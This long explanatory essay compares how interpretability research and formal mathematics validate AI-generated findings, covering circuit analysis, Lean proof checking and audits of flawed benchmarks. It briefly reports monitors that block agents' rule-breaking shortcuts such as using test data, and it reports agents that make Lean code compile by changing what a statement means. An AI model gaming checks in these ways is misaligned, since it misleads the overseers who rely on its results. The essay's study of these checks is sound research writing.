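# How Other Sciences Validate Machine-Generated Discoveries, and What Interpretability Can Borrow

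## What it takes to accept a finding made by a machine

Validation is how a field decides whether to accept a claimed result. A mathematician reads the proof, a biologist repeats the experiment, and a journal sends the paper to reviewers. For a long time, the labour of producing results limited how many needed checking. AI systems have loosened that limit. They write formal proofs, predict the shapes of proteins, propose hypotheses for laboratories to test and draft entire research papers, so researchers in those fields have had to decide which machine-generated results to accept and on what evidence. A field's validation regime consists of what it checks, who does the checking and what resources that takes. A good regime lets researchers delegate work to a machine and use the results without redoing the work.

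Interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute, reached this position more recently. AI agents now run experiments on neural networks and write reports on how they work. Unlike mathematics, interpretability has no formal checker that could settle most of its claims, so it has reason to look at how other fields handle an influx of machine-generated findings.

### The validation bottleneck

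Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes the problem using the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science advances through conjectures and refutations. AI agents, which are language models with a goal, a set of tools and some freedom to plan, have made conjectures abundant and cheap. Refutations still need laboratories and institutions, so they remain slow and expensive. According to the essay, the gap between the two is widening in most disciplines.

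The essay opens with José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent most of a decade finding out how certain superbugs pass on their resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for generating hypotheses. Two days later he had five ranked explanations, and the top one matched his team's. The company chose this success story about its own product, but it illustrates the bottleneck well. Penadés could see that the top answer was right because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A laboratory that hadn't would have had five plausible explanations and most of the work still to do, though with a much better idea of where to start.

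Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, traces the trouble to a lost filter. A plausible paper used to require expertise, data and time, and the expense kept out a good deal of unreliable work. AI cuts the cost of producing a plausible paper and does not cut the cost of checking one to a comparable degree. Ma's condition for a healthy system is simple, and letters make it simpler. If *c* is the cost of checking one result, *V* the number of results that arrive and *K* the checking capacity of the whole community, then the system holds up only while

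*c* × *V* ≤ *K*.

Machines raise *V*. Unless *c* falls or *K* grows, results either wait in a queue or get through unchecked.

Ma doubts that better AI will fix this by itself, partly because a better generator immediately multiplies output, while a better verifier still has to check results one at a time. That argument seems weaker where a machine can check each result with almost no effort, as with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. So *c* matters a lot, and it varies enormously. The ordinary output of a language model is at the bad end. According to *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), researchers can tell a supported answer from an invented one only by redoing the work, in which case delegation saves them no effort. Superficial checks don't help much either. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the whole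 research cycle, notes that machine-written code may run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm.

### What an interpretability finding looks like

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how the model does this.

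The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token. Twelve layers in turn read these lists and add to the numbers in them, and the model then uses the last token's final list to predict the next word. Each layer contains twelve attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and those before it, then moves information from the heavily weighted tokens into the current token's list. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the heavily weighted tokens.

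Wang and colleagues claim that three of the 144 heads copy the right name. They call these heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero), Name Mover Heads. On average, the three put an attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the team computed what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

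This shows what the heads can do. Whether the model relies on them for this sentence is a causal question. Answering it requires an intervention, which means changing the network's internal activity to see how the output changes. The two standard interventions are ablation and activation patching.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but later parts of the network may depend on its usual value, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name belongs in that position but removes which name it is.

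Activation patching swaps a contribution instead. The model runs on the original sentence, then on an altered one (with other names, say), then on the original again with one component's output replaced by its output from the altered run. If the answer changes, the component carried information that differed between the sentences. Wang and colleagues used a narrower variant, path patching, which alters only a head's direct route to the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 this way sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

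From there the team worked backwards to find a circuit of 26 heads (a circuit is a set of components that carry out one task together). Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer the Name Movers away from "John", and the Name Movers copy the remaining name. When the team ablated every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name.

Then the team ablated all the Name Movers at once, and the preference fell by only 5%. Other heads that do not normally do the copying had taken it over. Anyone relying on that ablation alone would have rejected a claim that had plenty of other evidence. Patching can mislead in the opposite direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case in which a patch changed the answer through a route the model had not been using before the intervention.

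Heads are parts that the network's designers put there. Researchers also look for features, which are directions in the 768-number space that each seem to stand for one concept. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite the activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. For name copying, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports features that match heads 9.6 and 9.9. It also reports that GPT-2 small uses quite different features for "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", although the heads are the same for both.

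It is also easy to draw wrong conclusions from features. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of this kind and looked for the features, out of 24,576, that best predicted failure. The top feature from this run, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, had the automatic label "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences. But when they removed the feature, accuracy on those sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%, and when they redrew the sentences with five random seeds, the feature ranked first only once. These results count against the explanation the label suggests, that the concept of encryption interferes with name copying.

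### What an interpretability agent does

Wang and colleagues did their work by hand. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent for the explaining part of the job. A person gives it a task, 20 example sentences and the list of components in the circuit. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, then takes the components one at a time:

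1. It reads measurements. At the start these are attention patterns and a "logit lens", which shows what words the activity at a given layer already favours.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It requests further experiments, with a reason for each, and a separate program runs them. For a name-copying head it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", to see whether the head's behaviour depended on someone giving something.
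4. It goes back to the first step with the new results, or stops and writes a short account of the component's function with the main evidence.

Each component took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. The result is a paragraph of English, and someone has to decide whether to believe it.

More recent systems also choose the hypotheses. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents with a library of 32 interpretability methods. People set only the objectives and evaluation criteria. One of the system's findings has the same form as the name-copying claim: a single head in a small language model, Pythia-1B, supposedly handles what another person believes. Zeroing the head cut accuracy on questions about that person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the matching questions about the facts stayed at 0.71.

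### Five questions for any regime

Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that no single framework can verify every scientific claim. Physics relies on mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments, while medicine relies on clinical trials. These standards can still be compared by asking the same questions of each. The questions are listed below, with the name-copying circuit as the test case.

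1. What exactly does the check cover? Often less than the claim. Wang and colleagues in 2022 found that a smaller circuit, without the backup heads, matched the full model's performance very closely, and only a further test, for completeness, showed easily that it was missing something. Scoring matters too. In their work GPT-2 small gets the task right 99.3% of the time, and in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 79.7%, largely, it seems, because the 99.3% counts every case where the right name outranks the wrong one and the 79.7% only those where the model goes on to write it.
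2. Who or what does the checking? For the 2022 circuit it was the people who proposed it. In Mechanist a verification agent inspects the experiments and GPT-5.4 adds a separate review. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers agents that invent more training methods than any person could rerun, so a monitor model reads the code of each one and blocks it if it breaks rules against shortcuts, such as using the test data. The monitor establishes that a method followed the rules. Whether the method works is a matter for the benchmark.
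3. What does a check cost? One ablation is cheap. The completeness test asks whether circuit and model still agree after the removal of any subset of the circuit, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues could only sample. Random subsets looked fine, but a targeted search found some on which circuit and model differed by 87% of the original preference.
4. How often do wrong results pass? This is the false-acceptance rate, and measuring it takes a supply of results that are known to be wrong. Nobody has an answer key for GPT-2 small. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gets round this with deliberate fakes, and a common test for SAE features rejected all 16 of them, yet ablation supported only 45% of the real features that the same test had accepted.
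5. What is left for people to judge? Someone still has to decide whether "copies the name" is a fair description of a head, and whether a few sentence templates are a fair sample of language. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on making AI safe is full of such hard-to-supervise tasks, to the point where most of its results could be wrong without anyone being able to tell. A good part of interpretability probably belongs in that category.

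### Checking each result, or checking the method

A field can test every result separately, or it can test the method that produces the results and then rely on it. Lean takes the first approach and checks every proof. Biologists trust AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, largely because it did well in tests where the answers existed but were hidden, and they now use individual predictions that no one has confirmed in a laboratory.

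Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, checked both the individual results and the overall method of one interpretability agent. To check each result, the agent writes a plan for each component that states which outcome would refute its hypothesis, runs the ablation or patching experiment, and keeps or drops the hypothesis accordingly. To check the method, they tested the agent on 84 small networks with 163 labelled components. The components' roles are known because the networks derive from short programs, and an agent can't recall those roles from the literature, as it might with the name-copying circuit.

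Even after checking its own work, the agent put only 79% of the components in the right category with the best of four underlying models. Most of the failures arose during that checking, through incomplete test plans, crashing code, or unresolved hypotheses.

A per-method check is attractive because the work it takes does not grow with the number of results, which relaxes the demand on *c* in Ma's inequality. However, it gives only an error rate, which does not identify which fifth of the answers is wrong. There is also little evidence that the rate holds beyond the 84 networks, which do things like counting and sorting. For a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, the evidence is one arithmetic circuit, on which the agent explained eight of ten components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six with GPT-5.4. The rate also applies to only one version of the method. When Khan and colleagues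 changed the agent's underlying model, the share of circuits whose overall task it described correctly ranged from 25% to 83%, so the test has to be repeated for each new model.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also caution, in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, that evaluators, which are often language models themselves, may be well calibrated for one property but not for another. Khan and colleagues used two model judges to score the written descriptions and kept the lower score. They compared the judges with human raters on 17 components and found substantial agreement. That result applies to descriptions of small synthetic circuits, so someone would have to repeat the comparison before using the same judges on a claim like the one about heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

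## How a proof checker accepts machine-found proofs

Lean checks every proof with its kernel, a program of several thousand lines that applies the same fixed rules of logic each time. Mathematicians who use Lean therefore don't have to test the checker against human raters again for each new kind of claim.

### What the kernel does

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem and_flip (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
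  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. P and Q are any two propositions, `h` is a given proof of "P and Q", and the goal is a proof of "Q and P". The second line is the proof. `And.intro` is a rule from Lean's library that takes proofs of two propositions and returns a proof of both together.

The kernel works out what the second line proves. `h.right` is the half of `h` that proves Q, and `h.left` is the half that proves P, so `And.intro` returns a proof of "Q and P". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had put `h.left` first, the line would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it because its rules treat the two as different statements, even though they are logically equivalent.

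Long proofs consist of steps of this kind, sometimes millions of them. People rarely write them all out. They write tactics, short commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction on n", and other parts of Lean expand these into full proofs. The kernel checks the expanded version, so a faulty tactic normally leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

Like a human author, a model starts from a statement with the word `sorry` where the proof should go, and it has to replace the `sorry` with a proof. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 200 such statements from graduate mathematics. One, from a set of probability notes, concerns a way of assigning sizes to sets in which the size of any two separate sets together is the sum of their sizes. The model has to prove that, under a continuity condition, the same holds for infinitely many separate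 sets. The models could run Lean code, read the error messages and try again, for up to 40 turns.

An answer counted only if the kernel accepted it and it declared no new axioms, because a model that can add any axiom can prove anything. Lean's main library, Mathlib, rests on three axioms, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that one command lists any others a theorem depends on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5% of the statements, though newer models are much stronger. For validation, the failures are more interesting than the score, because the checks identified them without anyone having to read the attempts.

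People still have to decide whether the Lean statement expresses what the mathematician meant, so a second person reviewed every statement in the benchmark.

### Why the source of a proof stops mattering

A human referee usually cares who wrote a proof, and a little arithmetic explains why. Let *p* be the share of an author's proofs that are right and *f* the referee's false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong proofs that the referee lets through. Suppose, for simplicity, that the referee accepts every right proof. Then the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is

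(1 − *p*) *f* / [(1 − *p*) *f* + *p*].

Suppose a referee misses 5% of wrong proofs (an invented number). If the author is right 90% of the time, about 0.5% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the author is right 10% of the time, about 31% are wrong. An accepted proof from the second author therefore deserves far less trust, even though the referee is equally careful in both cases.

When *f* is zero, the whole expression is zero for any *p* above zero, and the kernel's *f* is close to zero. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that the kernel's yes-or-no verdict on OpenAI's Lean proofs removes the need to trust the model. A bug in the kernel could still let a wrong proof through, so people sometimes run a proof through several checkers that different programmers wrote independently.

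The arithmetic matters even more when a system learns from its accepted proofs, because it will produce more of whatever gets accepted. If the judge is fallible, that includes wrong proofs of the kind the judge tends to miss, and each round of training makes them more common. A system that trains on proofs the kernel has accepted has this problem only to the extent that it can find bugs and loopholes in Lean.

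### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around this loop, announced it in July 2024 and published the details in *Nature* in 2025. AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than existed in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. Some translations changed the problem. This did little harm in training because a mistranslated problem is still a well-defined exercise, and AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

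A network of three billion parameters then worked on each statement one tactic at a time. Lean displays the current goal, which is what remains to be proved. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. Lean runs a tactic and returns either a new goal or an error. A tree search, adapted from DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, concentrates on the branches that look most promising. If a tactic splits the goal into two, the search must prove both. Once no goals remain, the kernel checks the whole proof.

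Every accepted proof became training data. The network learned to suggest the tactics that had worked and to better estimate how much of a proof remained, so it could prove slightly harder statements. When attempting the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each problem and trained on them until it could solve the original.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The comparison with the students favors the systems, because people translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem,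 while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, another DeepMind system scored 35 points on the 2025 problems within the students' time limit. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and the competition's own graders marked them. So the formal approach was slower and, for a while, also weaker, because a model that writes prose needs no translation and can skip routine steps. However, someone has to read the prose proofs to check them.

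### Ten answers in ordinary language

The First Proof challenge of February 2026 gave an idea of what that reading involves. Mathematicians set a blind test of ten research problems that they had solved but not yet published, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. The models had a week and answered in ordinary language.

According to Google DeepMind, its system Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, the best result. Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs with another that looks for flaws in them and sends them back for revision. Like a human referee, the checking model reads prose and can miss errors, so human experts gave the final verdict. The company says the count of six is based on the experts' majority verdicts, and that they disagreed about one problem.

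OpenAI had an internal model attempt all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. It first thought the model's answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the answer. It eventually rated at least five of the answers very likely correct.

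"Very likely correct" is a fair summary of the assurance expert readers can give within a few weeks, and that is workable for ten problems. The organisers also already knew a correct proof of each result, unlike researchers working on open problems.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results on open problems. In a more cautious release in August, it had published ten results, all with Lean proofs. This time it supplied formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promised more as it obtained them, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

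According to the tally in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems in the release and special cases for another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed progress on roughly one in eleven. Only 42% of the results, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof, and at that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

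That left more than half of the results for people to read. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repairing proofs and correcting claims to fixing an outdated citation. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

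Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is a little over 2%, but that counts only the errors found within days, so the full error rate may be higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but he expects some of the unformalized proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Leech and colleagues rightly point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics, but human authors don't usually need to repair 14 papers in the same week.

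A formal check catches mistakes like a wrong sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell University, who thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been easy to do, and readers would have known which results they could build on while reviewers concentrated on the rest.

Confirmation has been slower than correction. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting such emails is sensible for a reader with limited time and a low estimate of *p*, but it would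 also discard the correct results.

Some of the October results have since been strengthened. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science part of the release, lists a method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in roughly *n* to the power 9/4 steps. In late November, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI published a proof that 9/4 is the exact exponent, meaning that no method can achieve a lower one in the model of computation the proof used. The same batch included a faster Fourier transform, a subject the October release also covered. The main claims of both papers now have Lean proofs, so the kernel has checked more of this work than it had at first.

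A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but the proof may already be known, or nearly so. After the August release, mathematicians found that one result combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's initial announcement seemed to overlook this, although a co-author of the 2019 paper still called the new argument creative. The company had made a worse mistake in October 2025, when an executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature and that the executive deleted his post. Lean could have accepted all ten proofs even though they were not new.

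### How long the checking takes

Human experts are slow to check long proofs. The best-known case is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Hales submitted the proof, which relied on extensive computer calculations, to a journal in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to formalize the proof, which took more than a decade and finished in 2014.

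The formal route used to be slower because people had to write the formal proof, which took far longer than running the check. Machines now do much of that writing. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company said its model found the solution in 88 hours. Formalization and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Those 17 hours include writing the Lean code, so the kernel's check took only part of them. The kernel checks a theorem the size of `and_flip` in a fraction of a second.

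Hardly anyone seems to have timed the reading of machine-written proofs, so direct comparison is difficult. The closest case is from 20 November 2026, when, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step.

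Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of about 900 pages on the same problem without AI and had shared it with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians were still working through it and hadn't settled whether it was right. The checkers got through a far longer text in about a day, though the comparison is a little unfair to human readers, since Masullo's draft was unfinished and, by his own account, had problems.

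The human part of a formal check can take longer than the machine's. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another famous open problem. The company asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and they accepted it on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, matched the problem, and left the kernel to check the steps of the argument.

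In Ma's inequality, *c* × *V* ≤ *K*, a proof checker greatly reduces *c*, the expert time needed to check one result. Experts still have to check the statement, but not the proof. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so the checker saves more time on longer proofs. It saves the most on results like Yang–Mills, where experts would otherwise have had to referee 1,147 pages.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

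The five physicists said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version of the proof in ordinary language. They accepted the result anyway, which was reasonable given what the kernel had checked. Many mathematicians are uneasy about this way of working, in large part because of its speed. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, told Google DeepMind that he foresees serious "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. For the October release, the list of summaries alone was about 40 pages long. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his own favourite problems.

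Luong proposes making automated verification standard, using both Lean, which provides certainty, and models that can check arguments in ordinary language. This would deal with the backlog of unchecked proofs, but it would not help Lee's colleague, whose trouble was with the explanation.

The usual reply is that checking and understanding are separate jobs, and that machines can take over the first while people keep the second. Alex Davies, who also works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and choose the next questions. OpenAI has tried a similar division of labour. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that in late October the company asked outside experts to explain its computer science and physics results, and that the experts will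 receive the credit for their write-ups. One result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. The group examining the disproof includes the people who proposed the hypothesis.

A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone understands it, and mathematicians can use a verified theorem without having read its proof, as they already do with many theorems that people proved. In practice, the paper that explains a theorem may not contain the proof that was checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the accompanying Lean proof and found that they contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI allows that its models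 may have found two distinct proofs. But anyone who studied the paper to learn why the theorem is true was reading an argument that the kernel had not checked.

Some companies try to keep the two versions together. Axiom, a start-up that builds a proof-writing system, aims to publish in journals with a human-readable proof beside each Lean proof. It has had papers accepted, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). This is slower than posting 722 files but probably more useful to other mathematicians.

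How much the missing explanation matters depends on what people wanted from the theorem. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant parts of it. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so the kernel's acceptance of the proof adds little to what they already believed. Any new mathematics would have to be found in the proof's 17 million lines. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and Understanding AI reports that mathematicians will spend the next few months looking for insights in it.

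## What a passed proof check leaves open

The five physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills proof concentrated on the formal statement because the kernel can't check whether it expresses what the mathematicians meant to prove. The kernel establishes only that the proof proves the statement as written. The Lean reference manual therefore warns that a passed check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning.

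This correspondence is called statement fidelity, and it matters more now that models write much of the Lean code. Someone who spends a year formalizing a theorem will probably notice if the statement is wrong, but a model can prove a wrong statement in minutes, before anyone has looked at it closely. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes fidelity as a second bottleneck that appears once Lean code that compiles is easy to produce.

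### One theorem in three versions

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a good example. The Extreme Value Theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. If the set is K and the function is f, the conclusion in Lean is

```lean
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
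```

In words, there is a point x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) is at most f(x). Now suppose that the translator swaps the two halves:

```lean
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

This means that for every y there is some x with f(x) ≥ f(y). Since x may depend on y, we can always pick x = y, so the statement holds for any function on any set. It holds even for f(x) = x on the open interval from 0 to 1, where f has no maximum. Lean compiles both versions, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of the swapped one.

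Another version has the right conclusion but omits the assumption that K contains at least one point. It is false because an empty set has no maximum. A prover may waste a lot of time on it, but no proof of it will be accepted. The swapped version is more dangerous because it can be proved.

A statement can also be relevant but weaker than intended. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases in which equality holds. Several Lean versions include only the inequality. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a study of using Lean to check answers written in ordinary language, found even weaker statements. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement asserted that some number greater than 125 is equal to 129, which is true whatever the problem was.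 One person audited 45 of the 314 proved statements, giving an estimate that only about 43% of the 314 were faithful.

### Assumptions that cannot all hold

A vacuous statement has assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a vacuous theorem is true whatever its conclusion. Lecture slides from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, give the example "if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd." The kernel correctly accepts a proof of this, but the theorem gives no information about any number.

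Less obvious cases have reached published benchmarks. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, once included a problem about infinite repeating words made of the letters a and b. The problem assumes that N is the word's minimal period, the smallest positive shift that leaves the word unchanged. The Lean version left out "positive" and required only that no number smaller than N is a period. A shift of zero leaves every word unchanged, so zero is a period smaller than N, and no word can satisfy the assumption. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reproduces a model's proof that derives this contradiction and concludes the theorem from it, without any combinatorics. The statement has since been corrected.

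FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, also has an error involving zero. One problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2^n. The Lean version requires this for every n, including zero. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of zero as empty, so the sum for n = 0 is 0, while 2^0 is 1. No sequence meets that condition, so the theorem is vacuous.

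These errors are easy to miss because a formula in Lean can look exactly like the one in a textbook and mean something else. Lean gives every operation a value, even where a textbook would leave it undefined. For example, division by zero gives zero, and 2 − 3 is also zero if the numbers are typed as natural numbers.

### Extra axioms and faulty tools

A statement can have a sound proof and still be vacuous or unfaithful to the intended claim. In other cases the statement is fine but the proof is defective, even though Lean seems to report success.

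A proof can pass the check while relying on an unapproved axiom. The Lean manual notes that Lean can't check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others. A `sorry` in a supporting file also leaves a gap, possibly many steps from the main theorem. The command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals both problems. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to run it and to expect nothing beyond the three standard axioms.

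The other cause is a fault in the software around the kernel. A bug in older versions of Lean could make the software appear to accept a theorem that the kernel had never checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model, depended on it.

### What the 2026 audits found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan Lean statements for likely errors. For example, if a statement divides by something, one program tries to prove from the assumptions that the divisor isn't zero, and warns only if it can't. Other programs look for counterexamples or for contradictions among the assumptions. The team ran them on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, including corrected and converted editions, for a total of 10,318 problems.

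The programs produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were errors that a machine could certify, such as a counterexample, a vacuous theorem or an unsound axiom. More than half of the 398 were in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems, seemingly because it contained 199 axioms. Most of the other findings are warnings about operations like division, and many of those may be harmless. The same problem can also appear in several versions. So 4,833 out of 10,318 is not an error rate, but 398 certified errors is still a lot for benchmarks that people treated as self-checking.

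The errors can raise or lower a model's score. Two provers solved none of 20 problems whose flawed statements were impossible to prove. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weak statements raise scores instead. When the team tested provers on a corrected edition of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, their pass rates fell.

Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, audited 635 published proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover. None contained a `sorry`, and none used extra axioms beyond those needed to trust Lean's compiler. Under a stricter standard that trusts only the kernel, 11 of the Kimina proofs failed because they relied on compiled code for a calculation. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) ran the axiom check on every successful proof from smaller versions of Kimina-Prover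 and Goedel-Prover-V2 and found no omitted steps either. Gaps of this kind therefore seem uncommon in these models' proofs, and they are easy to check for.

Fidelity to the original problems was worse. An automatic score based on text similarity flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items on one test set as not matching the originals. Experts had found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of that in separate work, though a similar total doesn't show that the score flagged the right statements. Yang and colleagues had no proofs to audit for a third model, the full Goedel-Prover-V2, because the files its developers had released as proofs were the problem statements with `sorry` still in place.

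In research, a model often has to write the formal statement as well as the proof. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked eight systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for fidelity. The best system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search for definitions and test its code in Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the 227 statements but were accepted for only 57.7%. Three people then read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected, and the majority judged 54 wrong. So at least 23.8% of the agent's translations compiled but had the wrong meaning.

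Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent with and without its tools. Without tools, 54 of the 227 translations compiled and 45 were accepted. When the agent could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 were accepted. But the number that compiled but were rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. Lean's error messages concern grammar and types, so an agent can fix every reported error by changing what the statement means.

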